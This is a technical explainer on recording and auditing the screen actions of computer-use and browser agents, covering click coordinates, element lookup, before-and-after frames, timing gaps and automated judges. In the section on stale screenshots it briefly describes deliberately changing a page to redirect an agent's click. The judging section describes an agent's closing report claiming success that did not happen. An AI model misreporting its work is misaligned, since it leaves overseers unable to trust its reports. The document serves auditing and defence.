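# Recording the Actions of AI Agents That Operate Graphical Interfaces

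## How agents operate a screen and what gets recorded

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a whole desktop through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A browser agent works only in web pages, using screenshots, the page's underlying structure, or both. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer models that can do this, and developers use them for jobs such as entering data, filling in forms and testing web applications.

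An ordinary program refunds a customer by calling a named operation, and its log can record both the call and the reply. An agent that operates a screen issues the refund by clicking at a point it picks from a screenshot. Its log records the coordinates of the click and perhaps the screenshot, and a reviewer has to infer from these what the agent did.

### The observe-and-act loop

The model never touches the computer directly. A program around it, the harness, takes screenshots, sends them to the model and carries out the actions that the model requests. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, compares the harness to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". One turn of the loop runs like this:

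1. The harness captures the screen.
2. It sends the capture to the model, along with the task and usually the history so far. Whatever the harness actually delivers at this point (an image, a text version of the screen, or both) is the observation.
3. The model replies with a requested action, for example a click at a certain position.
4. The harness performs the action in the real browser or desktop.
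5. The harness captures the screen again, and the new capture becomes the next observation.

The loop ends when the model replies without requesting an action, or when the harness reaches a limit on the number of turns.

Some agents make several model calls for each action. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) timed two open-source agents, Agent S2 and GTA1. In Agent S2, a large model writes a plan for the step in words, and a smaller model turns the words into screen coordinates. After the click, another model call examines the new screenshot to judge whether the action worked. GTA1 produces several candidate actions in parallel, and a judge model picks one. Each click therefore has associated text, which the harness may or may not save. The text can be right even when the click is wrong. The same study attributed 23% of GTA1's errors to poor visual grounding, meaning the agent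 failed to find the right spot on the screen. Runs can also be long. Agent S2 needed 50 steps and more than 40 minutes to create one user account with restricted access.

Commercial tools now let the model request several actions in one reply. Anthropic's Claude documentation, *Computer use tool*, gives the example of a batch that clicks in a search box, types a query and takes a screenshot. The harness runs the actions in order and stops at the first failure. In OpenAI's version, the harness sends back one new screenshot after the whole batch, so there are no images of the states in between unless it takes extra screenshots. Batching also means that the number of steps can differ from the number of actions. In one of the set-ups that *ComponentBench* (2026) compares, a step can contain up to four actions, so a budget of 20 steps allows up to 80 actions.

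### Arguments and results

A requested action consists of a type and a few arguments. Anthropic defines 17 types and OpenAI defines nine, and the two sets overlap heavily. A click includes a position and sometimes a modifier key such as Shift. A typing action includes a string of text, a key press includes a key or a combination such as Ctrl+S, and a scroll includes a direction and an amount. No argument identifies the intended button or field. Typed text goes to whichever field has the keyboard focus. In Anthropic's tool, a click can omit the position and land wherever the cursor is, so a reader of the log has to work out the cursor's position from earlier entries.

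The result of an action contains even less information. Anthropic requires an image in reply to only two of the 17 actions, the screenshot and the zoom. For a click, the text "OK" is enough. That "OK" means the harness issued the click without an error, and it would be the same if the click had landed on empty background. Google instructs developers to return the page address and a fresh screenshot after the actions, which is better. Its newer models also attach a sentence of intent to each action, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." These sentences make a log far easier to read, but they describe only the intended action, so they would be the same whether or not the click hit its target.

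A reader can understand a call such as `refund(order=17, amount=40)` from the log without a screenshot, because the entry contains the operation, the order and the amount. The reply can also show whether the refund went through, though it may be false or incomplete. OpenAI also supports this kind of call. The developer defines each tool's name and arguments, and the application returns the output under an identifier that matches the call.

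Now take an agent at work in a company's web payments portal. Its instruction is to correct invoice 4471 from 1,200 to 1,020 and approve it. The raw log reads:

```
click (912, 604)
type 1020
click (912, 604)
```

The natural guess is that the agent clicked the amount field, typed the new figure and clicked Approve. Yet both clicks have the same coordinates. Perhaps the page rearranged itself after the correction, and the Approve button moved to where the field had been. Perhaps the second click merely landed in the field again and the invoice is still waiting. Or the first click hit Approve while the amount was still 1,200, and the digits went nowhere. (The numbers may not even refer to the physical screen, since harnesses often shrink a screenshot before sending it.)

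It is also unclear whether "1020" replaced the old digits or was added to them, because a single click in a text field normally places a cursor without selecting the contents. Google's sample harness avoids this problem by selecting and deleting everything in the field before it types. The model's request contained only the text, so a log of keystrokes would include the deletion but a log of the model's requests would not.

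### Screenshot, DOM and accessibility tree

Software can describe a screen in three ways, and a session's log depends a good deal on which one the agent used.

A screenshot is an image of the screen at one moment. Screenshots work for any application, which is why *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans several platforms, uses only screenshots in its main setting. But they show only how the screen looks. *Tactile* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) points out that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without revealing whether the word belongs to a button, or whether the button is enabled.

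The DOM is the browser's internal tree of the elements that make up a web page, such as headings, fields, buttons and text. Scripts on the page change it constantly as the user works. It exists only for web content, and it can include elements that are not currently displayed.

The accessibility tree is a structured list of on-screen elements that software provides for screen readers, the programs that read an interface aloud to blind users. Each entry gives a role, a name and often a value or state. The tree for the invoice page might contain a text box named "Amount" with the value 1,200 and a button named "Approve". Browsers provide these trees, and so do desktop systems such as macOS and Windows. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a companion to the desktop tool, warns that the tree often has no useful entry for interfaces drawn on a canvas, for embedded video or remote desktops, or for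 frames that load from another site. Liu and colleagues add that trees can be out of date or misleading.

An agent that reads the tree can refer to its target directly. Anthropic's browser tool gives the model a list with entries like `button "Search" [ref_4]`, and the model then requests a click on `ref_4`. On its own, a record of "click ref_4" doesn't identify the target any better than a pair of coordinates does, because the tag loses its meaning once the page navigates or changes significantly. But if the operator has saved the list with the record, a simple lookup shows that `ref_4` was the Search button. With coordinates and a saved screenshot, a person or program still has to interpret the image to work out what was clicked.

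### Who may hold a record

Several parties can each hold part of the story.

The harness operator, meaning the company or developer that runs the harness, is in the best position to record a run because the instruction, observations, requests and actions performed all pass through its program. Anthropic notes that screenshots, mouse actions and keyboard inputs stay in the operator's environment, but the operator may not keep them. Each screenshot takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units used to measure and bill model input, so some harnesses drop old screenshots from the conversation during the run. An operator that saves only the final conversation loses those screenshots.

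The model provider receives what the harness sends and returns the requested actions. It cannot see the screen between captures, and it learns what the harness did only from the results the harness sends back. How long it keeps this traffic depends on its terms. A provider that also runs the browser holds much more. According to *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a product it has since withdrawn, OpenAI kept screenshots and browsing history until the user deleted the chat, then removed them within 90 days. Authorised staff could open them to investigate a security incident or handle a legal matter. Business customers' compliance logs included the conversation but not the individual actions, so a firm could have had to answer for a payment without holding a log of the clicks that made it.

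A browser host is a company that runs browsers in its own data centres for other people's agents. AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* lists what such a host can capture: changes to the DOM, clicks, scrolls, form entries, error messages and the browser's network requests. The host may never receive the instruction that led to the clicks. Browserbase records every session unless the customer turns recording off, while Cloudflare records only if the customer turns it on.

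The operating system can supply details that the harness lacks if someone installs a recorder. The recorder used for the *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), built to capture people's computer use, stores the time of each event, the program and window title, the cursor position, the element with keyboard focus and the element under the cursor. Recording the element under the cursor would help considerably in telling the two identical clicks apart.

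Finally, the server of the visited site, here the payments portal, receives the browser's requests, and a well-built portal keeps a history of who changed which invoice and when. The portal does not have the agent's screenshots or the instruction the agent was given. It receives the network address of the machine running the browser, and if the agent works under an employee's login, the portal's history may well attribute the approval to the employee.

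### What the records are for

Debugging is the most common and least demanding use of these recordings. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) advises developers to save full transcripts and draw the predicted clicks onto the screenshots. This can show that the model wasn't at fault. For example, browser screenshots leave out drop-down menus drawn by the operating system, so the model fails to use a menu that its screenshot doesn't show.

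People supervise the agent while it runs. AWS offers a live view that lets a person take over the browser, and OpenAI tells developers to ask the user for confirmation immediately before the agent confirms a financial transaction. For the invoice, the supervisor needs to see the screen before the agent clicks Approve. This is harder when actions are batched, because one reply from the model can contain both the correction and the approval, so Anthropic advises developers to place the check before each action in the batch.

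Investigating an incident requires more from the record. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start from an agent that has emailed out information it should not have disclosed. An investigator must establish what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They distinguish actions that a log covers from actions that a reader can recover, using the example of a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the returned data. The invoice log contains every action with its complete arguments, but a reader still cannot recover the actions. Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from the record, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent kept the rule, however many events it contains. For example, if the company requires a manager's consent for approvals above 1,000, nobody can tell from the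 invoice log's three lines of clicks and digits whether the agent complied.

In a dispute, an outsider reads the record, perhaps a supplier who expected 1,200. The supplier has no reason to trust the company's record, so the company has to show that nobody altered it afterwards.

For invoice 4471, then, a reviewer would need roughly the following.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Evidence | Likely holder |
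|---|---|---|
| Was invoice 4471 the one on the screen? | Screenshot or DOM from just before the first click | Harness operator, browser host |
| What lay under (912, 604) at each click? | DOM or accessibility tree from that moment, or a screenshot with the click drawn on it | Harness operator, browser host, operating-system recorder |
| Did 1020 replace the old figure or join it? | The field's value after the typing, and the keystrokes the harness really sent | Harness operator, browser host |
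| Had the model received a picture of the corrected amount before it requested the second click? | The observations and requests, in order | Harness operator; model provider while it retains them |
| Did the portal accept the correction and the approval? | The portal's own change history | Visited site |
| Who gave the instruction, and did a person confirm the approval? | The instruction and any confirmation, with times | Harness operator |

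Some recorders already produce entries that let a reviewer answer the second of these at a glance. *Work2Skill* (2026), a system that records people's work so that agents can learn from it, stores a click as "Left Click push button - Calendar", with a time in milliseconds and a link to the matching frame of the screen. With a similar entry for the second click, the reviewer could see whether the target was Approve or the amount field. However, the linked frame shows the screen at about the moment of the click, so the reviewer may need a later frame to confirm the effect.

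## Turning click coordinates and keystrokes into readable actions

A pair such as (912, 604) identifies a point only if the reader knows its coordinate space, the grid in which the position is expressed. A click on a web page usually involves three grids. The model gives positions in pixels of the screenshot it received, which the harness has often shrunk. The physical screen has its own grid, usually with more pixels than the screenshot. The browser lays out the page in CSS pixels, counted from the top left corner of the visible page area. On a sharp modern display, one CSS pixel often covers two physical pixels in each direction, which the browser reports as a device pixel ratio of 2.

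### Converting the position

To find out what the agent clicked, a recorder converts the position twice:

```
physical x = model x × (physical width ÷ model image width)
physical y = model y × (physical height ÷ model image height)

page x = (physical x − page origin x) ÷ device pixel ratio
page y = (physical y − page origin y) ÷ device pixel ratio
```

The page origin is the physical position of the page area's top left corner, just below the browser's tabs and toolbar.

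Suppose the screen used for invoice 4471 measures 2560 × 1600 physical pixels and the harness sent the model an image of 1280 × 800. Both ratios are 2, so (912, 604) becomes the physical point (1824, 1208). Subtracting the page area's origin, (0, 180), and dividing by the device pixel ratio of 2 gives the page point (912, 514). A lookup at that point returns the text box "Amount" at the time of the first click and the button "Approve" at the time of the second, because the page layout changed between the two clicks.

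If nobody logged the scale factor, a reader can map the same pair to several other points. Reading (912, 604) as physical pixels gives the page point (456, 212). Reading it as a page point is a mistake that's harder to notice, because the horizontal position is right and the vertical one is 90 CSS pixels too low. The lookup may then return the button in the row below, with no sign of an error. If the model's image had measured 1440 × 900, a size that OpenAI recommends, the correct page point would have been about (811, 447).

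Anthropic tells developers to keep the scale factor to map clicks back to the screen, but the sample logging function in the same documentation stores only the action, its parameters and its result. A developer who copies the sample will need the saved screenshots to recover the coordinate grid the model used, and another source for the screen size. Guessing the scale factor is risky because it is often not a round number. One of Anthropic's examples scales a 1512 × 982 screen by about 0.88.

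The conversion gives the place where the click should have landed, but a faulty harness may have clicked elsewhere. Anthropic warns that if a developer forgets to scale the coordinates, every click will be off by a consistent amount. The log should therefore also record the position the harness passed to the operating system or browser, along with its unit. The unit matters because, for example, a Mac with a high-density display captures screenshots at twice the resolution of the coordinates that mouse commands use. Every entry should also include the page origin, which changes when the window moves, and the pixel ratio, which usually changes when the page is zoomed.

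Shrinking the screenshot also reduces precision. By Anthropic's figures, a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840 × 2160 screen is about 5 pixels wide in a 1280 × 720 image. Each pixel of the model's image covers a 3 × 3 block of physical pixels, so a click near the edge of a small control can resolve to the neighbouring control.

### How the main tools express positions and actions

Anthropic and OpenAI express positions in pixels of the screenshot. Google uses a grid that runs from 0 to 999 on each axis whatever the size of the screen. On that grid, the invoice click would be about (712, 755), which looks just like a pair of pixel positions. A reader who drew it onto the 1280 × 800 screenshot would put it 200 pixels too far left and 151 too low. (Google's sample code divides by 1,000 rather than 999, but on this screen the difference never reaches three pixels.)

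| | Anthropic, desktop tool | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Pixels of the full screenshot | Pixels of the screenshot | Grid of 0 to 999 |
| Number of actions | 17 | 9 | 20 for browsers, 17 for desktops, 10 for Android |
| Right click | Separate action | A click with a `button` argument | Separate action |
| Modifier key held during a click | The click's `text` argument | The click's `keys` argument | Separate key-down and key-up actions |
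| Drag | Start and end, or separate press, move and release | A path of points | Start and end, or separate press, move and release |
| Scroll | Direction and number of wheel clicks | Horizontal and vertical amounts | Direction and pixels, 300 if omitted |

These differences can easily cause errors in a program that turns logs into sentences. In Anthropic's tool, the argument `text: "shift"` makes the harness hold down the Shift key during a click, but type the word "shift" in a typing action. A Ctrl+click appears as one entry in an OpenAI log and three in a Google log. Anthropic's zoom action returns an enlarged part of the screen, but the model's next click still uses the full screenshot's coordinates, so a reviewer who draws the click on the zoomed image will put it in the wrong place.

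Older logs may contain the screen size because Anthropic's previous tool required developers to declare it. The current tool rejects that setting. *OpenAI computer use*, a guide from Orgo, a company that hosts computers for agents, tells developers to delete the declared width and height because OpenAI's model now reads the size from the screenshots. For both tools, the saved image may therefore be the only record of the coordinate grid. But the saved file can be larger than the image the model worked from, because Anthropic's earlier tool silently shrank images above a size limit and OpenAI still resizes very large ones.

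A log built from the model's requests alone would also include clicks that never happened, because not every requested action is carried out. When one action in a batch fails, Anthropic has the harness answer each later action with a fixed text that begins "Not executed". Google's safety system can block an action or hold it until the user confirms.

### Looking up the element

Hit testing means finding the element at a given point. Browsers do it for every click to decide which element receives the event, and scripts can do the same with `elementFromPoint`. This function takes a point on the page in CSS pixels and returns the topmost element that accepts clicks. `elementsFromPoint` returns the whole stack of elements at that point. Anthropic's *Kapture Browser Automation*, a directory page for a third-party browser connector, lists `elementsFromPoint` among the operations an agent can use.

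A click on Approve may hit a piece of text or an icon inside the button, so the recorder walks up the DOM until it reaches an element with a role such as button or link, and takes the name from that element.

The harness should run the lookup immediately before it sends the click. If it waits until afterwards, the click may already have removed the button, and the lookup will return whatever took its place. (The page can still change in the last few milliseconds before the click lands.)

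Desktop systems offer a similar lookup through their accessibility interfaces. On Windows, a program passes a screen position to UI Automation and receives the control at that position, with its name, type and bounding rectangle. The recorder behind the *A11y-CUA Dataset* uses this kind of lookup to identify the element under the cursor. The operating system's interfaces covered the browser's tabs and address bar but missed changes within web pages, so the developers added a Chrome extension that sends DOM events to the same log. The recorder also periodically saves whole accessibility trees, but it waits 15 seconds before saving a changed tree, so the element stored with a click is better evidence of what was clicked than the nearest saved tree.

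### Element references

When the model identifies its target by a tag such as `ref_4`, the recorder has no coordinates to convert. In Anthropic's browser tool, the harness keeps a table that links each tag to its element, so it can click the element even if the layout has moved it. The two clicks on the invoice page would have had different tags even though they landed on the same spot.

Playwright, a widely used library for controlling browsers, tags elements for agents in a similar way. Playwright's *Keyboard & Mouse* lists clicking by reference as the default for buttons, links and form elements. OpenAI's standard computer tool uses coordinates, but the company also offers a browser toolset that gives the model page text, controls and tabs. Developers can also write their own tools, which may select an element with a locator, a rule such as "the button named Approve". This kind of locator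 is easier to read in a log than a numbered tag because it includes the target's name.

The table of tags exists only in the harness, and Anthropic's servers can't detect an outdated tag. The company warns developers not to renumber tags the model already has, because an old tag would then silently point to a different element. If a harness did this, `ref_9` could be Approve in one saved list and Delete in the next. Each log entry therefore needs the role and name of the element the tag referred to, and a link to the list the tag came from. That list can come from a full reading of the page or from a search such as "add to cart button", so the operator has to save the output of both.

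Anthropic's browser tool also has an action that sets a form field's value directly. Its log entry contains both the field's reference and the new value, much like a named operation in an ordinary program. If the agent had used it on the invoice, the log would have shown that the field was set to 1020, and a reader wouldn't have to work out which digits the typing replaced.

### Keystrokes, scrolling and drags

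A readable entry for typed text needs the role and name of the element that had the keyboard focus. A script can get the focused element from the browser, and UI Automation supplies it on Windows. (The typed text may be a password, which the log must mask.)

Focus matters even more when an agent works without the mouse. Anthropic suggests keyboard shortcuts for menus that the model has trouble clicking, and its tool can press Tab four times in one action. A log entry such as "Tab × 4, Enter" contains no screen position. In the sessions recorded for the *A11y-CUA Dataset*, blind and low-vision participants didn't use the mouse and made an average of 179 key presses per task. Tab and the arrow keys accounted for 72% of their keystrokes. Almost none of this input would be intelligible without a record of the focus.

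What a shortcut does also depends on the program. The A11y-CUA recorder labels a key combination with its likely purpose where it can, such as "copy" for Ctrl+C. The label is useful but still a guess, because Ctrl+D saves a bookmark in Chrome and copies a cell downwards in Excel. Ctrl+V is clear enough, but the keystroke doesn't show what the agent pasted, so the recorder has to read the clipboard or the field.

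A single `type` action can also produce several events. Google's sample harness may click a position before clearing the field, and may press Enter after typing, which submits some forms. To select the old contents, the harness presses Meta+A, which works on a Mac. Windows and Linux use Ctrl+A, so there the harness would probably delete one character and add 1020 to the rest. The field's value afterwards would show that the deletion failed.

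Scrolling acts on whatever is under the pointer. Three wheel clicks move a list of invoice lines if the pointer is over the list, but move the whole page if the pointer is in the margin. When a list reaches its end, browsers often pass the remaining movement to the page. The entry should therefore name the area that scrolled and give its position before and after. This also helps interpret later clicks, because a scroll changes which element is at a given point on the page.

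For a drag, the recorder has to look up the elements at both ends. "Dragged from (200, 300) to (600, 300)" could mean selecting text, moving a file or changing a price slider. The A11y-CUA recorder stores the program and element at each end, the duration and, for sliders, the change in value. If the agent presses and releases the button in separate actions, the recorder has to join them. It should also flag a press with no matching release, since the next mouse movement would continue the drag.

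### Merging raw events

A recorder in the operating system receives far more events than the model requested. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder built to collect human demonstrations for training agents. It runs in the background and captures screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and accessibility trees. A typical task can produce thousands of low-level events. Once these events are merged, the 22,625 tasks in the dataset average 18.6 steps each.

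| Raw events | OpenCUA recorder | A11y-CUA recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse movements | Keeps the start and end as part of the next click or drag | Samples the position about twice a second |
| Wheel turns | Adds them up into one scroll in one direction | Stores the direction and amount |
| Key presses | Joins consecutive presses into a string | Stores each press and omits releases |
| Key combinations | One hotkey action | One hotkey event with a likely purpose |
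| Press, move, release | One drag | One drag if the pointer moved at least 6 pixels |

Thresholds like the 6-pixel one remove much of the noise from shaky hands, but they can hide real changes. If an agent moves a slider by five pixels, the A11y-CUA log contains a press and a release but no drag, so it doesn't show that the slider's value changed. An audit log should keep the raw events next to the merged ones so a reviewer can check a doubtful merge.

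When the operator is recording an agent, merging key presses into text also lets the operator detect dropped characters by comparing the model's request with the operating system's record. If the model's request is to type "1020", the operating system should record four key presses that merge into "1020". If they merge into "120", the harness or the application dropped a character.

Wang and colleagues also match each action to an earlier video frame. For a click, they go back to the moment before the mouse began to move, then search backwards for the last visually distinct frame. Otherwise, a cursor already resting on the button would show a model in training where to click. An auditor wants that evidence, so an audit log shouldn't copy this rule.

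### Where the lookup fails

Hit testing often fails in the same places as the accessibility tree. If a button is drawn on a canvas, the lookup returns only the canvas. A remote desktop has the same problem, though an operator who controls the remote machine can run a recorder there. For a frame from another website, an ordinary page script gets only the frame, but the harness can often use the browser's automation interface to repeat the lookup inside it.

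In other cases, the lookup returns a real element that is of little use. A click on an unlabeled icon may resolve to a button with an empty name. Long lists often reuse a small set of row elements as the user scrolls, so in a list of invoices, a stored path to "the fifth row" may later lead to a different invoice. Saving the row's text when the click happens avoids this problem.

Overlays are trickier because what is visible and what receives the click can differ. If a transparent layer covers Approve, the DOM lookup correctly returns the layer, which receives the click, but a screenshot with the click drawn on it would suggest that the agent pressed Approve. If the agent clicks a menu drawn by the operating system, the DOM lookup is wrong because it returns the page element behind the menu. Running both the DOM and desktop lookups will often expose the conflict.

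When no lookup works, the recorder can save an enlarged crop of the screenshot with the click marked, and a person or a model can describe the target. Wang and colleagues used a similar method to have a Claude model write reasoning for their recorded steps, giving it a red marker at the click position and a zoomed-in patch of the screen. The log should label descriptions made from these images as interpretations.

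### A readable log entry

An entry for the second invoice click could look like this:

```
summary            Clicked button "Approve"

RAW VALUES
request            click (912, 604)
coordinate space   model image, 1280 × 800
screen             2560 × 1600 physical pixels
page origin        (0, 180) physical pixels
pixel ratio        2
click sent         physical (1824, 1208), no error

RESOLVED ELEMENT
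page point         (912, 514)
element            button "Approve"
method             DOM lookup just before the click

STATED INTENTION
model's words      "Approve the corrected invoice."
```

The program that writes the summary should use only the resolved element and the action sent. If the lookup fails, the summary becomes "Clicked at (912, 604), target unknown", and if the harness skipped the action, it becomes "Not executed". The intention stays in its own field because it is the model's account of what it was trying to do. Google's tool supplies an intention for each action, but in Anthropic's example one sentence precedes a batch of two actions. The entry may therefore need to note that the sentence covers more than one action.

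Suppose the model had written "Select the amount field to check the figure" and the agent had clicked Approve. If the log records the model's words and the click separately, a reviewer can see at once that the click didn't match the stated action. The reviewer would miss the mistake in a log that combined them into "The agent checked the amount."

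## Recording the result: screens before and after each action

The log entry for the second invoice click shows that the harness sent a click to the "Approve" button without an error, but a reviewer can't tell from the entry whether the portal approved the invoice.

An action passes through three stages, and each needs different evidence. The harness has *dispatched* a click when it has passed the click to the browser or operating system, which the harness's log can show. The interface has *received* the click when an element reacts, for example when the button turns grey or a spinner appears. The click has had its *intended effect* when the portal lists invoice 4471 as approved for 1,020, which only a later state of the page or the portal's own history can show.

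A click can fail between any two of these stages. It may land on a dialog that opened a moment earlier, or the portal may receive the approval and reject it because the amount doesn't match the purchase order. A click can also succeed when the next image shows no change, as happens when it opens one of the menus that Anthropic warns are missing from browser screenshots.

To check the later stages, recorders save images of the screen before each action (pre-action frames) and after it (post-action frames).

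### Matching frames to actions

Many logs store only one screenshot per step, since the screen after one action is usually also the screen before the next. The reader then has to know whether each screenshot was taken before or after the action with the same number, and published work uses both conventions. Screenshot 3 shows the state after action 3 in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) and the state before action 3 in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu et al., 2026).

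Suppose every action on the invoice worked and the log stores pre-action frames. A reader who takes them for post-action frames will conclude that every action failed:

| Step | Action | Frame stored with the step | Mistaken conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click (912, 604) | Amount 1,200, field not selected | The click missed the field |
| 2 | Type 1020 | Amount 1,200, field selected | The typing had no effect |
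| 3 | Click (912, 604) | Amount 1,020, awaiting approval | The approval failed |

The opposite mistake happens when the log stores post-action frames and the reader draws the third click on the frame for step 3. The Approve button may already have disappeared from that frame, so the click will seem to have hit empty background. VeriCUA, a program that checks recorded runs, avoids both errors by requiring each dataset to declare whether its frames come before or after the action.

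A log with only pre-action frames also has no image of the last action's result. *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026) turns recorded runs into training examples, and a run of N steps yields only N−1 pairs of before and after images. For the invoice, the missing image would show the approval. The harness has often already captured that screen for the model's final reply, so the operator only needs to save it.

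When the model requests several actions at once, they may share one post-action frame, and the log should list the actions it covers. In a newer sample from OpenAI, the model can write Python scripts that operate the desktop, and its instructions are to check the screen "after a short group of actions". The script controls when screenshots are taken, so an operator who wants a frame for every action has to add the captures to the harness.

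Even a correctly labelled pre-action frame may be too old. *CUA-Suite* (2026), a collection of human demonstrations, avoids frames that show the cursor on its target, as the OpenCUA recorder does. For one of its tests, it takes each frame halfway between consecutive actions. If the actions are ten seconds apart, the frame is five seconds old when the user clicks.

### When to take the later frame

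A frame taken too early shows the old page or a half-drawn new one. If the harness waits too long, something else may have changed the screen.

The simplest rule is to wait a fixed time after each action. Sample code from Orgo waits one second. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) used a similar rule in *Desktop-Delta Bench* to record people working on a Linux desktop. They filmed the screen at ten frames per second, set a one-second window for each event, and kept the last frame before the window and the first one after it. Reviewers accepted only 1,550 of the 2,732 pairs of frames. In the rest, the later frame didn't clearly show the action's effect, or more than one action could have produced the change. Slow drawing, notifications, incomplete saves and background programs can cause the first problem.

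Waiting until the page is idle works better for slow pages. Playwright, for example, can wait until a page has had no network traffic for half a second. But a portal that constantly checks for new messages may never go that long without traffic, and a page can keep redrawing after its last request.

A recorder can also check the image itself. The method in *T2T Technical Report* (2026), which extracts training data from video tutorials, finds a moment of change and then looks for nearby frames where the pixels have stopped changing. This avoids capturing an animation halfway through, but it can still choose a frame too early if the portal shows a steady "Saving…" message for three seconds.

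For an audit log, the best choice is probably to wait for the screen to settle, with a time limit, and to record which of the two ended the wait. For an approval or a payment, it's worth taking one frame soon after the click to show that the interface received it, and another once the result should have appeared. (The extra frames do take up storage.)

A recording needs an action log even when its frames are good. Pillai and colleagues point out that a saved and an unsaved file may differ on screen by one character in the title bar. They also asked eight models to identify each action from the frames before and after it. The best models scored 0.96 out of 1 on clicks, but the top score for drags was 0.76. Keyboard commands were harder still, and the best model named their exact keys only 46% of the time. Frames also need timestamps, because the best model put three shuffled screenshots from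 one recording in the right order in only 65% of cases.

### The gap between the screenshot and the click

By the time a click lands, the screenshot the model used to choose it is usually several seconds old. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured this gap on ten desktop tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 operating an Ubuntu virtual machine. Xu logged when the harness captured each screenshot and when it dispatched the resulting action. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a single reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds for browser agents. A faster model would shorten the gap. Batching actions lengthens it, because the last action in a batch relies on the same screenshot as the first.

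Jiang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change that can happen in the meantime:

| Change | Example from the study | On the invoice page | Where a reviewer could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed layout | A rotating banner moves on, and the click opens a different promotion | A late notice pushes Approve down, and the click hits another button | The element under the click |
| Changed data | A ticket price rises from $500 to $700, above the user's $600 limit | A colleague changes the amount on the server, and the page refreshes | The values on the page just before the click |
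| Expired state | A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it | The portal ends the session | A disabled button, or the page after the click |

Researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. The three agents that clicked elements by reference made no layout errors, while the seven that clicked by coordinates made all of them. All ten agents failed every test with changed data or expired state. A reference keeps the click on the right button, but it doesn't show whether the price next to the button has changed.

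If a reviewer draws the click on the model's screenshot, it will appear to hit Approve even when it landed on something else. The reviewer needs that screenshot to judge the model's decision, and a second one from the moment of the click to see what the click hit. Without the second screenshot, the reviewer could easily blame the model for missing a change it had no chance to see.

Someone who controls a web page or a program running on the same desktop can also cause such a change deliberately. Both studies found that this can redirect an agent's click while the model's reply looks entirely correct.

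A new screenshot taken just before the click supplies the missing image. Xu built a check that takes this screenshot and compares the area around the click, the rest of the screen and the list of open windows with their earlier state. The check takes less than 0.1 seconds, about half of it for the screenshot. It detected the change in all 180 trials where something visible had changed, and raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials. But it missed nearly all changes to the page's structure that didn't affect its appearance.

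Jiang and colleagues instead monitor the DOM and the sizes of elements while the model is working. Their check adds less than 0.05 seconds per action and prevented the errors in all 14 test cases. It leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click lands, and it can't detect a desktop window that covers the browser. An operator who wants a thorough record should therefore save both a fresh screenshot and a fresh reading of the DOM, which takes very little time compared with a delay of several seconds.

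Both checks stop the action when they detect a change, which will also stop many harmless clicks on pages full of advertisements and live widgets. A recorder can instead save the new capture, flag the difference and let the harness decide whether to continue.

To measure the gap at all, the log needs at least four times for each action: when the harness captured the observation, when the model's reply arrived, when the harness dispatched the action, and when it captured the post-action frame. With a fresh capture added, the timing of the second invoice click might read:

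```
observation captured    14:03:07.12
model reply received    14:03:12.94
fresh capture           14:03:13.01
click dispatched        14:03:13.09
post-action capture     14:03:14.40   screen settled
```

The model's screenshot was 5.97 seconds old when the harness sent the click, but the fresh capture was 0.08 seconds old. If a person had to confirm the approval, the wait would fall between the model's reply and the dispatch of the click, and the screenshot could be minutes old. All the times should come from one clock. Otherwise, if the browser runs on another company's machine whose clock is two seconds slow, the post-action frame will seem to come before the click.

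### Judging success from recorded frames

Operators with thousands of recorded runs can't have people review them all, so many use a model as the judge. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,019 runs that people had already labelled as successes or failures. Each judge received the last five screenshots along with the agent's actions and reasoning. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. On 284 hard cases it was right 69.7% of the time, the same score a judge would get by calling every run a failure.

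In two-thirds of their mistakes, the judges accepted an incomplete task as a success, probably because they relied heavily on the agent's own text. Removing that text changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while choosing different screenshots changed only 5–7%, about as many as running the same judge twice. If an agent ends by reporting that it approved the invoice, such a judge may well accept the task as a success even if the invoice was not approved.

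Rosset and colleagues' verifier for web tasks examines the images more closely. It rates how relevant every screenshot is to each requirement of the task, and scores the run with and without the screenshots to find claims that the images contradict. It wrongly accepted between 1% and 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two older judges.

VeriCUA first looks over the recorded steps and frames, then turns the instruction into requirements, such as "the amount is 1,020" and "the invoice is approved". Next it chooses what to inspect more closely. It can search the action log, open or enlarge a frame, read text from an image, or search a saved accessibility tree. Each finding must cite a check that VeriCUA actually ran.

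Under VeriCUA's rules, a frame captured after an action can show that the agent met a requirement. The agent's closing message and a frame from before the action, such as one with the cursor over Approve, count only as evidence of intention, though either may suggest where to look next. VeriCUA makes up to three passes through the recording, looking first for support and then for contradictions. It marks a requirement as met only if every completed pass finds support, and as unmet only if separate checks contradict it. If the evidence is inconclusive, it uses a quick verdict that a model gave at the start, based on the last five frames and the agent's text. This happened in 23% of the runs from WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks.

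VeriCUA's accuracy was 87.2% on the full OSReward set, 70.4% on its hard cases and 82.7% on WebArena. It beat the three simpler judges that Sun and colleagues ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. On the full set, it scored only 0.2 points above OSReward's own single-call judge, which also used Gemini 3 Flash. VeriCUA's extra work helped mainly on the hard cases, where the single-call judge scored 57.0%. In one hard case, a phone task, a map shown 18 steps before the end included a closer park than the one the agent chose. Two of the three simpler judges accepted the run.

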